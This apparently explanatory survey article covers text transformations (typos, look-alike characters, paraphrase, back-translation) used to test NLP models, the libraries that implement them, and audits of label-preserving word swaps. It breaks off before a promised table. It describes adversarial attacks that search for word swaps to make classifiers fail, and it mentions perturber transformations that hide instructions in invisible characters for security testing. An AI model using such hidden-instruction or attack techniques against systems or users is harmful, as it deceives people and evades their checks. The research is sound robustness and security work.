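# Text transformations as a test of language-model robustness

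## What a text transformation is and how it tests a model

A text transformation is a function that takes text and returns a changed version of it, such as the same sentence with a typing error or in different words. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) apply transformations to the benchmarks they use to score language models. If the change doesn't affect the correct answer, a model that handles ordinary variation in language well should score about the same before and after. In practice, scores nearly always fall, and researchers have disagreed since about 2018 about how much the drop means.

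A classifier is a program that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. For example, the sentence "A warm and funny film", from a film review, has the label "positive". A transformation that imitates typing errors might change it to "A warm and fumny film", since M is beside N on the keyboard. One that swaps letters for look-alikes might produce "A wàrm and fùnnÿ fílm", and one that rewords might produce "The film is warm and amusing". A robust classifier should label all four sentences "positive", because a human reader would.

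*NL-Augmenter*, by Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (journal version 2023), presents a large library that includes code for all three kinds of change. The typing-error function picks a few letters at random and replaces each with a letter from a nearby key. The look-alike function compares letters as 24-by-24-pixel images and substitutes close matches. The library can also reword an English sentence through back-translation, which translates it into German and then back into English, often changing a few words.

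A transformation produces perturbed text, and a benchmark rewritten in this way is a perturbed test set. The test depends on label preservation, which means that the correct answer is the same before and after the change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as label-preserving if it keeps the expected answer the same and removes no information that the question requires. This is less strict than requiring the same meaning, since a rewording of the review that dropped the word "warm" would say less than the original but would still be positive.

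An edit that a reader barely notices can greatly change a model's input, because most language models do not process text letter by letter. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. If the model's vocabulary has a token for "funny" but none for "fumny", the typo replaces one familiar token with several fragments, perhaps "fu", "m" and "ny". Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, similarly argued that a keyboard typo leaves most of a word intact but often breaks the patterns that a translation system relies on.

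### The basic test

The simplest test has four steps.

1. Run the model on the original, "clean" examples and record its score, usually accuracy (the share of answers that are correct).
2. Apply the transformation to the text of each example and keep the original labels.
3. Run the same model on the perturbed test set and score it against those labels.
4. Subtract the second score from the first. The result is the score drop.

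Suppose a classifier gets 94% of 1,000 reviews right when they are clean and 88% when they contain typos. The score drop is 6 percentage points. Some authors instead report the relative drop, which here is 6 divided by 94, or about 6.4%.

Many transformations leave many examples unchanged. A function that converts British spellings to American ones, for instance, does not alter most sentences. The transformation rate is the share of test examples that the transformation changed, and a score drop is hard to interpret without it. If the typo function had altered only 600 of the 1,000 reviews, all 60 lost answers would be among those 600 (assuming the model gives the same answer to the same text), and the drop on altered reviews would be 10 points. In the experiments of Dhole and colleagues, one transformation changed 1% of the sentences in a benchmark of short film-review sentences and 21%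 of the texts in a benchmark of full-length reviews. Neither score changed, but the result for the short sentences is almost no evidence of robustness, since 99% of them were unaltered.

The choice of clean examples for the first score also matters. In *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021) kept their perturbed sets to about 500 examples each to save computation, and compared each set with the "parent" examples it came from. A sample of 500 may happen to be easier or harder than the full benchmark. Comparing it with its parents removes that problem and structures the test as an experiment, in which the transformation is the intervention and the change in score is its effect.

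### Filters, new data and attacks

Transformations are one of several ways to learn more about a model than a single benchmark score shows, and libraries often bundle them with others, such as filters. A filter is a yes/no rule that selects existing examples with some feature, without changing their text. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of reviews shorter than 50 words. If a classifier does worse on those, the filter has exposed a weakness, but length may not be the cause, because short reviews may also differ from long ones in other ways, such as being more sarcastic. A filter also cannot test a model on examples that the benchmark does not already contain.

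Newly collected test data can cover subjects missing from the original data. Mille and colleagues wanted to know how summarisation models would handle a subject absent from their training data, so they gathered news articles with Covid-19 keywords for two datasets that predate the pandemic. No transformation of the old articles could have produced these. But new texts differ from the old in many respects at once, and somebody has to write or collect the correct answers, whereas a transformed text keeps the original's labels. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) cites a reading-comprehension dataset that cost $60,000 for 96,000 question-answer pairs.

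An adversarial attack changes the input to lower a particular model's accuracy. It is easy to confuse with a transformation because it contains one. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into four parts. A goal function defines success, such as a wrong label. Constraints limit the permissible edits, for instance to words close in meaning to the original. A transformation proposes candidate edits, and a search method queries the model repeatedly, keeping the candidates that bring the goal nearer. In the paper's example, a classifier labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. The attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier labeled the new sentence negative with 100% confidence.

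Applying a text transformation on its own does not require the model being tested, so a tester can prepare one perturbed test set and run every model on it. An attack also searches for examples that make a particular model fail, so it produces a new set for each model it targets.

### Average case and worst case

The two approaches estimate different quantities. Average-case robustness is the performance to expect when a given kind of variation turns up at random. Worst-case robustness is the performance that remains when each text arrives in the version most damaging to the model. Tan and colleagues put both into one procedure. For each test example *i*, with correct answer *y*, the tester generates a set *C* of candidate versions that vary in one respect only, such as typing errors. The model *M* answers every candidate, and a scoring function *S* marks each answer. Over *n* examples,

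$$\text{average case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in C_i} S(y_i, M(c)), \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{c \in C_i} S(y_i, M(c)).$$

The gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy can be very large. If every review in a benchmark has ten versions with typos and the classifier gets nine of each ten right, its average-case accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. Real attacks come close to this. Morris and colleagues trained a small neural network on 3,000 film-review sentences. It scored 77.3% on clean text and 2.2% under an attack that searches through synonym swaps.

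Tan and colleagues argue that worst-case tests are needed because people who write test examples by hand cannot guess which ones a large model will fail, and so overestimate its reliability. But they say the search for failures must be confined to one realistic kind of variation to give a meaningful lower bound on the model's score. Strictly, this bound is the lowest score among the candidates tried. Many attacks change spelling, vocabulary and grammar together and produce text nobody would write, and early attacks often changed the correct answer too, which inflated their success. Mille and colleagues are warier of the whole approach. Following Bowman and Dahl, they object that adversarial methods mix up examples that are rare in the benchmark with examples outside the intended range, and they prefer to test more of the rare ones.

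Whether the worst case or the average case matters more depends on how the model is used. Spammers keep trying until a message gets through, so the worst case is close to what a spam filter faces in use. For a service that sorts customer reviews, the average case is the better guide, provided the artificial typos resemble the ones customers make. The basic test, which uses one randomly perturbed version of each example, gives a rough estimate of the average case. Dhole and colleagues state that their library currently measures only the average case.

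### Invariance and directional expectations

The transformations described so far leave the correct answer unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a test suite called CheckList, describes two kinds of test. An invariance test applies a label-preserving change and expects the same prediction. A directional expectation test applies a change that should move the prediction in a known direction. One such test added a sentence such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines. A sentiment model's score should not become more positive after the addition, and the test counted a rise of more than 0.1 as a failure. The expected result can also be a specific label. If two questions about the population of England are duplicates, a model should label them non-duplicates once "England" is replaced with "Turkey" in one of them.

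Ribeiro and colleagues found faults in commercial products with both tests. In November 2019, Google's sentiment service failed 20.8% of the invariance cases in which only a place name changed and 34.6% of the directional cases with an added negative phrase.

Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks the relation between two outputs of a program when nobody knows what either output should be. The tests therefore work on unlabelled text, such as the airline tweets, but passing them does not show that a model's outputs are correct. A classifier that called every tweet positive would pass every invariance test. The basic test, which needs labels, would catch this classifier in the first step.

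### One function for training and testing

A transformation that preserves labels turns one labelled example into two. The same code can transform a test set to produce a robustness test or transform training data to produce extra training examples, a practice called data augmentation. Morris and colleagues reuse the transformations and constraints from their attacks for augmentation, and the library of Dhole and colleagues applies its functions to training, development and test data.

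The contributors to that library tagged each transformation with its intended purpose, but the purpose made little difference to how hard the resulting test was. Transformations meant for augmentation lowered the scores of four models by averages of 4% to 13%, while those meant for robustness testing lowered them by 8% to 14%. Label preservation matters equally in both uses, because wrong labels in training data train the model to make errors and wrong labels in a test set cause correct answers to be scored as mistakes.

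### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

This research tests two kinds of model, and the test works a little differently on each. A fine-tuned classifier starts as a pretrained model, which has learned general patterns from a large body of text. Developers then train it further on labelled examples of a single task. For example, RoBERTa, a widely used pretrained model from 2019, becomes a film-review classifier after training on several thousand labelled review sentences. The version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested classified 94.8% of a standard benchmark correctly. The classifier takes only the review as input and outputs a probability for each label, so scoring is mechanical.

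Large language models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually get no extra training for a benchmark. The tester writes a prompt with an instruction, the question, often a list of answer options and sometimes a few solved examples. The model generates text in reply. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues ask the model for the letter of its answer, which they compare with the answer key.

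A prompt can be changed in more places than a classifier's input. Romanou and colleagues add typos and stray spaces to words and reword questions, much as one would for a classifier. They also put quotation marks or blank lines at the beginning and end of the prompt, and add material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. None of this changes the problem the model has to solve. Generated answers can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, and they acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to wording may include some of that variation.

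### Origins

The method came out of machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2018) scrambled words and added typos in the input to translation systems, and also trained systems on such noise. In 2020, CheckList provided behavioural test suites and TextAttack provided adversarial search. Large collections followed in 2021. Robustness Gym brought several kinds of test under one interface, and TextFlint covered English and Chinese. The first version of *NL-Augmenter* (2021) offered 117 transformations and counted 12 in CheckList. Attention then moved from test examples to prompts. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) generated 4,788 adversarial prompts, with changes ranging from single characters to whole sentences, and ran them across 8 tasks and 13 datasets.

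## How a library of transformations is built

A transformation library is a collection of short programs with a common format. Each program changes a text, usually using a resource such as a keyboard map or a dictionary, and its settings control how much the text changes. Resources and settings differ between libraries, so the "typos" transformations in two libraries can produce tests of very different difficulty.

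The table below shows the sentence "John likes expensive Italian pizzas" after eight kinds of transformation. The leetspeak, reordered and paraphrased versions appear in *NL-Augmenter*, and the other five are hand-made illustrations.

| Kind of change | Result | What the function needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typo | John likes expenaive Italian pizzas. | A map of neighbouring keys |
| Look-alike characters (leetspeak) | Jo4n lik3s 3xpensiv3 1talian pizzas. | A table of similar shapes |
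| Scanning error | Jobn likes expensive Italian pizzas. | Text-recognition software, or a table of its errors |
| Inflection | John like expensive Italian pizza. | A grammatical tagger and a list of word forms |
| Synonym | John likes expensive Italian pizza pies. | A lexical database |
| Back-translation | John loves expensive Italian pizza. | Two translation models |
| Reordering | Expensive italian pizzas, John likes. | A grammatical parser and rules |
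| Paraphrase | John is fond of expensive Italian pizzas. | A language model |

### Changing letters

The simplest keyboard-typo function draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each letter in a text. If the number is below a threshold *p*, the function replaces the letter with one from a neighbouring key. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value called the seed, so anyone who runs the same code with the same seed gets the same typos.

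Under this rule, a word of *L* letters contains at least one typo with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

Mille and colleagues used thresholds of 0.02 and 0.05, which would change about 10% and 23% of five-letter words. At the lower threshold, the 31-letter pizza sentence would stay unchanged slightly more than half the time, so a test set of such short sentences would have a low transformation rate.

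The Python library nlpaug distributes typos differently. By default it selects 30% of the words in a text and alters 30% of the characters in each, within set minimum and maximum counts. If it selects "expensive", it changes two or three of the nine letters. This concentrates the errors in fewer words and makes each affected word harder to recognise.

The keyboard map also depends on the language. nlpaug has maps for about a dozen languages, including Thai, Turkish and Hebrew, and NL-Augmenter has a version for Indian languages that uses the standard InScript layout. Chinese typists usually enter characters by spelling their pronunciation in Latin letters (pinyin), so NL-Augmenter's Chinese function swaps characters for others with similar pinyin.

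Real misspellings often don't come from hitting a neighbouring key. Another NL-Augmenter function looks words up in published collections of common errors, and each word with a known misspelling has a 0.2 probability of being replaced by one. These errors are individually more realistic, but the function can only misspell words in those collections.

Look-alike functions imitate the way people disguise words, for instance to get insults past a filter. NL-Augmenter's version turns an image of each letter into a list of 576 numbers and finds the letters with the most similar lists. The contributors then removed some bad matches by hand, since the nearest neighbours of "v" were mostly variants of "y". *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a library from IBM Research, has a stricter variant that replaces Latin letters with visually identical ones from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а". The model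 then receives different tokens, although a reader sees no difference.

Libraries produce scanning errors in two ways. One NL-Augmenter function draws the sentence as an image and reads it back with Tesseract 4, a widely used text-recognition program, in English, French, Spanish or German. This produces real recognition errors, but only those that Tesseract makes on computer-drawn text. nlpaug instead uses a table of typical confusions, such as reading "I" as "1", which lets the tester set the error rate directly.

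### Changing words

An inflection function changes the grammatical form of words. NL-Augmenter's version reduces each content word to its dictionary form, then replaces it with another form picked at random. In the documentation's example, "served as 33rd Premier" becomes "serve as 33rd Premiers". The function restricts its choice by the word's part of speech, so that a word with several meanings keeps the intended one. The contributor adapted the method from Morpheus, an attack that Tan and colleagues published in 2020, which searches for the word forms that reduce a given model's performance most instead of picking them at random.

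Synonym functions usually rely on WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. NL-Augmenter's function replaces randomly chosen words with their WordNet synonyms. But most common words have several senses. WordNet lists "wish" as a synonym of "like" in the sense of "would you like to come?", so a function that ignores context could produce "John wishes expensive Italian pizzas". To avoid this, perturber chooses each synonym according to the word's sense in its sentence.

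Morris and colleagues handle the same problem with constraints that check each candidate after the swap. A constraint can require the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one, or it can run a grammar checker on the result. It can also compare numerical representations of the old and new sentences and reject the swap if they are too far apart. These checks make bad swaps rarer but leave more texts unchanged.

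WordNet also records which words are more general than others. Another NL-Augmenter function uses this to replace a noun with a broader or narrower one. For example, it can replace the name of a dish with "food", giving "John likes expensive Italian food". The new sentence is true whenever the old one is, but it contains less information. Its sentiment label stays the same, but it can no longer be used to answer a question about which dish John likes.

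### Rewriting sentences

Back-translation can change vocabulary and grammar together. In an example from NL-Augmenter, translating "Andrew finally returned the French book to Chris that I bought last week" into German and back produces "Andrew eventually gave Chris the French book I bought last week". The tester can get stronger changes by choosing a different language or passing the text through several languages in a row.

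Translation models sometimes drop part of a sentence or add to it, so Mille and colleagues rejected any back-translation whose length in characters differed from the original's by more than 35%. The news articles passed this check 99.8% of the time, but the dialogue inputs only 78% of the time. The check catches missing clauses but not a wrong word of about the right length. It also changes which examples are in the test, since the 22% of dialogue inputs that failed may be the hardest to translate. Comparing scores on the remaining examples with scores on their originals measures the drop fairly for those examples, but not for the rejected ones.

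Reordering functions keep most of a sentence's words but change their order. One uses a model to label the parts of a sentence by their role, such as who acted, where and when, and then swaps parts according to fixed rules. It turns "Alex left for Delhi with his wife at 5 pm" into "Alex left for Delhi at 5 pm with his wife". Another function uses one neural model to propose several reorderings of a sentence and a second to write a fluent paraphrase for each. It works only on single sentences and returns nothing for longer texts.

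Language models can also rewrite a sentence freely. A paraphrasing model tends to stay close to its input, so one NL-Augmenter function prevents it from reusing a fraction of the original words (0.7 by default) or any pair of adjacent words from the original. Newer libraries send the text to a general-purpose language model with an instruction. One of them, perturber, has separate instructions for changing only the vocabulary, changing only the sentence structure, simplifying the language, and rewriting in a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike register.

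Text reworded by a model is more natural but harder to control. A keyboard function changes only letters, while a model asked to reword a question may also make it clearer. Tran warns that free paraphrasing can raise accuracy for this reason, so a score on paraphrased questions depends on both the tested model's sensitivity to wording and the quality of the new wording.

### From the GEM suites to NL-Augmenter

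NL-Augmenter grew out of test suites that Mille and colleagues built for GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text, such as summaries or restaurant descriptions. They made 80 test sets for 12 datasets. Of the 80, 31 were subsets chosen with filters, 24 came from transformations and 25 contained other data, such as the Covid-19 articles and samples of the training data. There were only five types of transformation: back-translating text, adding typos, removing final punctuation, replacing numbers and shuffling the input's components.

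Text generation is harder to test because a system's output can change after a transformation and still be good. A transformation may also have to change the reference text. For example, if a function replaces 54 with another number between 0 and 100 in the data that a system must describe, the correct description changes too. The framework therefore allowed transformations to edit the reference text along with the input.

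Mille and colleagues argued that no small team could list all the variation in language that matters, and they opened their code to outside contributions. The organisers then ran a workshop to which participants submitted Python code instead of papers, in return for co-authorship. Each contributor filled in a class, which is a template for a piece of software. A simplified class for keyboard typos might look like this:

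```python
class KeyboardTypos(SentenceOperation):
    tasks = [TaskType.TEXT_CLASSIFICATION]
    languages = ["en"]
    keywords = ["character", "rule-based"]

    def generate(self, sentence):
        random.seed(self.seed)
        result = ""
        for letter in sentence:
            if letter in NEIGHBOURS and random.random() < 0.05:
                letter = random.choice(NEIGHBOURS[letter])
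            result += letter
        return [result]
```

The first line specifies the data format that the function accepts, here a single sentence. Other formats are for pairs of texts or a question with its answer. The next three lines list the tasks and languages the function is suitable for, and keywords for searching. The `generate` method transforms the input and returns a list, because some functions, such as paraphrasers, produce several versions of each input. Because the functions share this structure, a tester can run any suitable one over a dataset without learning how it works.

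Contributors also had to supply test cases, which are sample inputs with their expected outputs. These checked that the code ran properly and quickly showed reviewers what a function does to real sentences. At least two reviewers examined each submission, and some submissions had five or six. In the second phase, most reviewers were contributors themselves, and the organisers made the final decision. The discussions were public, and most contributors had to revise and resubmit.

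The organisers received 170 submissions and accepted 140, of which 117 were transformations and 23 were filters. They rejected duplicates, along with transformations that changed the meaning in ways nobody could measure or changed the correct label without recording it. They almost always accepted functions that used fixed rules and an established resource such as WordNet. For functions based on machine learning, they looked for measured results or a previously published method.

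This process tests the code and filters out obviously bad ideas, but it is weak evidence that the transformations preserve labels. Reviewers looked at example outputs but did not check a sample of transformed benchmark items against their labels, and a function that works on five example sentences can still fail on others. One accepted function swaps colour words at random, and its own example changes "orange" to "misty rose" in a shopping list of "3 apples, 1 orange, and 4 bananas".

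### Quasi-paraphrases and tags

Some of these results follow from NL-Augmenter's deliberate choice to accept rewordings that are not logically equivalent to the original. Its standard is close to what the linguists Bhagat and Hovy call a "quasi-paraphrase", a sentence that conveys approximately the same thing. The library also includes human errors, social variation in language, changes of style, and artificial codes that a person can still read.

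The looser standard is reasonable for a robustness test, since few real variations in language are logically equivalent. A strict standard would rule out replacing "pizzas" with "food" or adding "in my opinion". The library can also include hashtags, slang, emoji, Pig Latin, and sentences in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. People can read all of these, but they rarely write in Pig Latin, so a model's failure on it has little practical importance.

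It also admits texts whose meaning has clearly changed. One of NL-Augmenter's example variants of the pizza sentence is "John is a big fan of Italy, especially of the rich and cheap pizzas." Another function replaces an even number of adjectives or adverbs with their opposites, on the assumption that two reversals cancel out. In its example, Steve goes from being "able" to recommend films about "beautiful minds" to being "unable" to recommend films about "ugly minds".

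Other functions change the meaning on purpose. One swaps the subject and object of a sentence, and another removes negations. They are useful for tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the tester needs pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. They don't suit a basic robustness test, because it keeps the original labels even when they no longer apply. Anyone who runs the whole library over a benchmark in such a test will therefore count some correct answers as errors.

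Tags are meant to help with that choice. They record a function's purpose, suitable tasks and languages, the linguistic level it works on (such as characters, words or syntax), whether it uses rules or a model, and how much computing it needs. Four more tags describe its effect on the text's meaning, grammar, readability and naturalness. The values for meaning include "always-preserved", "possibly-changed" and "always-changed".

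NL-Augmenter reports 89 tags for meaning, of which 40 are "always-preserved", 33 are "possibly-changed" and 12 are "always-changed", so fewer than half of the tagged functions are marked as keeping the meaning every time. For naturalness, only 18 tags are "always-preserved". Annotators filled in the tags by hand, and Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have been inconsistent. They suggest this as one possible reason why, in their experiments, functions tagged as keeping the meaning unexpectedly lowered scores more than those tagged as possibly changing it.

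The tags also show that the library is uneven. It has 44 tags for changes to words but only six for characters, three for syntax and three for inflection. Another 25 are for functions that work on several levels. Most of the transformations are for English. The mix reflects what contributors chose to write, so an average score over the whole library gives a lot of weight to word swaps and is not an estimate of how a model copes with typical variation.

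### How the other toolkits differ

NL-Augmenter includes a comparison with earlier libraries, most of which appears below.

| Library | Transformations | Task-specific ones? | Filters? | Main resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | 12 | No | No | WordNet, language models, Wikidata |
| nlpaug | 16 | No | No | WordNet, language models, a paraphrase database |
| TextAttack | 19 | No | No | WordNet, language models |
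| Robustness Gym | Fewer than 20 | No | Yes | WordNet |
| TextFlint | 80 | Yes | Yes | Language models |
| NL-Augmenter | 117 | Yes | Yes | WordNet, language models, place names, abbreviations, emoji and others |

The counts are a rough guide at best. NL-Augmenter counts gender-swapping functions for German and Spanish separately, and it has two functions that convert numerals to words. But its style-transfer function, which can imitate Shakespeare, the Bible, tweets and romantic poetry, counts as one. TextAttack's total includes functions with several variants too. Counting transformations also favours a library built to collect them, and the other tools had different aims.

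CheckList is mainly a method for deciding what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues ask the tester to fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are the invariance test, the directional test and the minimum functionality test. A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple labelled examples that check one ability. It is modelled on the unit tests programmers write for individual parts of a program, and it needs no transformation. A tester who follows the grid is more likely to notice an ability that no test covers, while one who starts from a list of 117 functions may simply run what is there.

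TextAttack is modular because attacks are made of separable parts. A researcher can keep the same synonym transformation but replace a search method that changes the most important words first with a genetic algorithm, which combines promising candidates over several rounds. TextAttack also checks every transformed text against its constraints, whereas NL-Augmenter's reviewers approved each function once and the library then uses its output without checking it. Automatic checks scale better than human review, but they are only as good as the similarity measure they use.

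nlpaug grew out of the need for more training data. nlpaug's *Natural language processing augmentation library for deep neural networks*, the description of an early release, lists two ways to combine functions. "Sequential" applies them one after another, and "Sometimes" applies a random selection. For training, this randomness is an advantage, because it makes the extra examples more varied. For testing it is a nuisance, since a drop in score could come from any of the functions involved.

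Robustness Gym provides a shared interface for running filters, transformations, attacks and specially written test sets, which previously required separate tools with incompatible formats. When Goel and colleagues tried it with a team that was building a sentiment model, it revealed performance drops of 18% or more. The first version of *NL-Augmenter* pointed out that Robustness Gym relied on existing libraries for its transformations. The two projects are therefore more complementary than competing, since NL-Augmenter supplies functions and Robustness Gym provides a place to run them.

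*TextFlint* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) separates universal transformations, such as typos, from those that make sense for only one task. The distinction matters because task-specific transformations can use knowledge of the labels. For example, if a model must find place names, a function can lengthen a place name and correct the label to match. TextFlint also has tools for each step of testing, from choosing the transformations to producing a written report on the results.

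### One name, several kinds of typo

A study that reports a score drop under "typos" may have used any of the methods above. NL-Augmenter alone has functions that replace letters with ones from neighbouring keys, swap adjacent letters, insert known misspellings, and add or remove spaces. perturber has a plain typo function and a "realistic" one that mixes keyboard slips, phonetic errors, doubled letters and missing spaces. A language model can also write the typos.

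Default settings differ even for the same kind of error. LangCheck, a Python toolkit that wraps nlpaug's functions, lowers the default share of altered characters from 0.3 to 0.1 and removes the upper limits on how many characters and words can change. A researcher using nlpaug's defaults and another using LangCheck's could therefore run the same underlying code but test their models on quite different amounts of noise.

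Upper limits on the number of changed words make the noise weaker in longer texts. nlpaug's function for random character errors changes 30% of the words in a text, up to a maximum of ten, and skips words of fewer than four characters. It alters about three words in a ten-word sentence if all of them are long enough, but only ten words, or one in thirty, in a 300-word review. A model may therefore look more robust on long texts only because they contain proportionally fewer errors. The letter-by-letter method has no such limit, so at a threshold of 0.05 it would alter about 23% of five-letter words however long the text is.

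If one paper reports a drop of 2 points under typos and another reports 12, the second model may be more fragile, or its test may have been noisier. To compare the two figures, a reader needs to know the kind of error, the error rate, any limits on the errors and the transformation rate, and preferably to have the code. Testing both models on the same perturbed test set would be better still.

### perturber and exact repetition

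Tran argues that each new study reimplements the transformations it needs, partly because existing tools tie them to other software. Brittlebench, for example, combines its transformations with the code that runs and scores the models. Tran built perturber to deal with this problem. It only takes a text and returns a changed one, so researchers can run models on the benchmark and score them with whatever software they prefer.

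The central function of perturber applies exactly one transformation per call. The researcher passes it the text, the name of the transformation, any settings and a seed. For transformations that use fixed rules, the output depends only on these inputs and the code. perturber resets its random number generator before every call, so the typos in the hundredth question do not depend on the 99 questions before it. A researcher who reruns only that question, or splits the benchmark between several computers, gets the same typos.

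NL-Augmenter's classes also accept a seed for repeatability, but perturber guarantees that each call is repeatable. Its seed defaults to zero, and a letter-by-letter function that starts from the same random numbers each time could put its errors at similar positions in every question. Researchers can avoid this by using a different seed for each item and recording it.

The catalogue contains 68 transformations in 11 families, one of which is a control that returns the text unchanged. Several others make familiar changes, such as altering words, characters or layout, or paraphrasing the text. A newer family rewrites JSON schemas, which specify the structure a model's output must follow, such as fields for "reason" and "answer". Reordering the fields permits exactly the same answers, but it may make the model write its answer before its reasoning. Tran lists this family among the features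 that distinguish perturber from earlier tools.

Researchers can use perturber as a Python library, from the command line or as a network service. All three call the same function. Tran compared the library with the service 378 times and found identical output each time. The rule-based transformations also gave the same results when repeated 20 times with each of five seeds. These checks used a small set of texts, but they address the important question of whether two teams with different software will give their models the same input.

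Rewrites by a language model cannot meet this standard, because the model may word its output differently each time and the company that runs it may update or withdraw it. For this reason, perturber keeps its sixteen model-written rewrites separate and excludes them from the guarantee. Researchers who use them can still make a study reproducible by publishing the rewritten questions for others to reuse.

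The catalogue also labels each entry by whether it counts as a robustness test. Eight do not, including some that hide instructions in invisible characters. They remain available for security testing, but researchers can use the label to exclude them from robustness tests. Tran also used a language model to check how often each family of transformations preserves the text's meaning, which goes further than NL-Augmenter's hand-assigned tags.

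Shared definitions help only if other researchers adopt them, and perturber is too new for that to have happened. A shared definition of "typos" also doesn't show that the typos in the catalogue resemble the ones people make, so two studies can use the same unrealistic test.

### Why the order matters

Researchers often combine transformations, because real messages can contain slang, typos and missing punctuation at once. Since perturber has no special feature for this, the researcher feeds the output of one call into the next, which makes the order explicit.

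Tran illustrates why this is necessary with two functions, one that capitalises each word and one that removes the space between two words. Capitalising "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld". Merging first leaves only one word to capitalise, so the result is "Helloworld". The two strings may split into different tokens.

With more complex functions, the order in which they are applied can affect whether a change survives. If a tester adds typos to the pizza sentence before substituting synonyms, the synonym function skips "pizzaa" because WordNet has no entry for it. In the opposite order, the sentence could end up with both a synonym and a typo. Back-translation after typos may remove them, because a good translation model often translates a misspelled word as the intended one. A tester who thinks the sentences still contain typos would then be scoring the model under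 test on ordinary paraphrases.

Three transformations can be applied in six orders and four in 24, so testing every order soon becomes impractical. A report on a combined test should give at least the order, the seeds, and the score for each transformation on its own. Without the separate scores, readers cannot tell whether one transformation caused most of the drop or the model failed only when several changes occurred together.

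## Whether transformed text keeps its meaning

When a transformation changes the correct answer, the basic test counts a right answer as an error. Swapping a single word can be enough to cause this. In a benchmark of film reviews, a positive review describes "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". A testing tool that takes related words from a knowledge graph (a database of links between concepts) replaced "powerful" with "terrible". Both words can describe a violent storm, but a terrible film is a bad one. The tool kept the label "positive", so a classifier that correctly answers "negative" is marked wrong.

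Software testers call this a false alarm. The example above comes from *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022), a study of how often false alarms occur.

### How often word swaps change the answer

Huang and colleagues audited four tools that change words. Three of them search for swaps that make a model fail: a genetic algorithm; BAE, which uses the language model BERT to fill in a blanked-out word; and PSO, which uses the knowledge graph. The fourth, CheckList, expanded or contracted phrases and changed names at random.

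Each tool altered 400 texts from each of five datasets, 8,000 in total. Three of the datasets contained film reviews, restaurant reviews, and pairs of questions that may mean the same thing. The other two were for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT classifiers failed on 3,262 of the altered texts. Huang and colleagues drew 100 of these failures per dataset and showed each one to three crowd workers, all native English speakers with degrees. The workers chose a label for the altered text and rated how natural it was, how hard it was to label and how closely its meaning matched the original's. A failure counted as a false alarm if the label most workers chose differed from the original.

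By this measure, 44% of the failures were false alarms. Based on the workers' ratings, 71% of the cases also fell below the standard for keeping the original meaning, and 57% fell below the standard for natural English. Only 15% met both standards.

These figures apply to tools that substitute words. Huang and colleagues chose such tools partly because they produce more bad test cases than other kinds, and the audit included no typo generators. A keyboard slip that adds a stray letter to "powerful" may confuse a reader, but it rarely produces a different adjective.

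The 44% is also a share of only the failures, which include a disproportionate number of false alarms. When a swap reverses the meaning of a review, a good classifier changes its answer, and the test counts that as a failure. False alarms made up about 18% of all 8,000 altered texts (44% of the 40.8% that failed). The paper gives 1,435 as the number of genuine errors, but that is 44% of the 3,262 failures, so it must be the number of false alarms. The genuine errors would number about 1,830.

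The tools may not have caused all of the 44%. People also disagree with benchmark labels on unaltered text, and the workers in this study labelled only the altered versions. Two researchers rechecked 87 doubtful cases, which should have removed careless answers but not errors in the original labels.

### Why automatic checks miss these changes

Many tools, like TextAttack, can reject an altered text if its embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, is too far from the original's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when a model produces very similar embeddings for two words or texts.

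This works badly when a single word changes, because all the other words still match. The original word and its replacement may also have similar embeddings. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.846 between BERT's embeddings of "reject" and "accept", and 0.978 between those of "Tom" and "Jack".

Their own software, AEON, also compares a window of about five tokens around each change. Its meaning score is

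$$0.1 \times \text{lowest window similarity} + 0.2 \times \text{average window similarity} + 0.7 \times \text{whole-text similarity}.$$

The "terrible" review scored 0.58, well below AEON's threshold of 0.87 for sentiment. Filtering with this score and a second one for naturalness reduced the share of reported failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%.

The required score is higher for the other two tasks because an edit that preserves the correct answer in one task can change it in another. Replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" leaves the sentiment positive. In an inference task, however, the original sentence contradicts "I went out for the movie", while the edited one supports it. Checking edits on film reviews therefore provides little evidence about their effect on exam questions.

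### What happens when the limits are tighter

An earlier audit, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), shows how much a model's measured fragility can depend on these checks. It examined two attacks that swap synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Three of the five researchers also worked on TextAttack.

Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the original and changed texts were. Morris and colleagues objected that two sentences can look similar because they differ in only one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

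They then raised the minimum word and sentence similarity until people generally agreed that the text kept its meaning, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on TextFooler's attacks against BERT.

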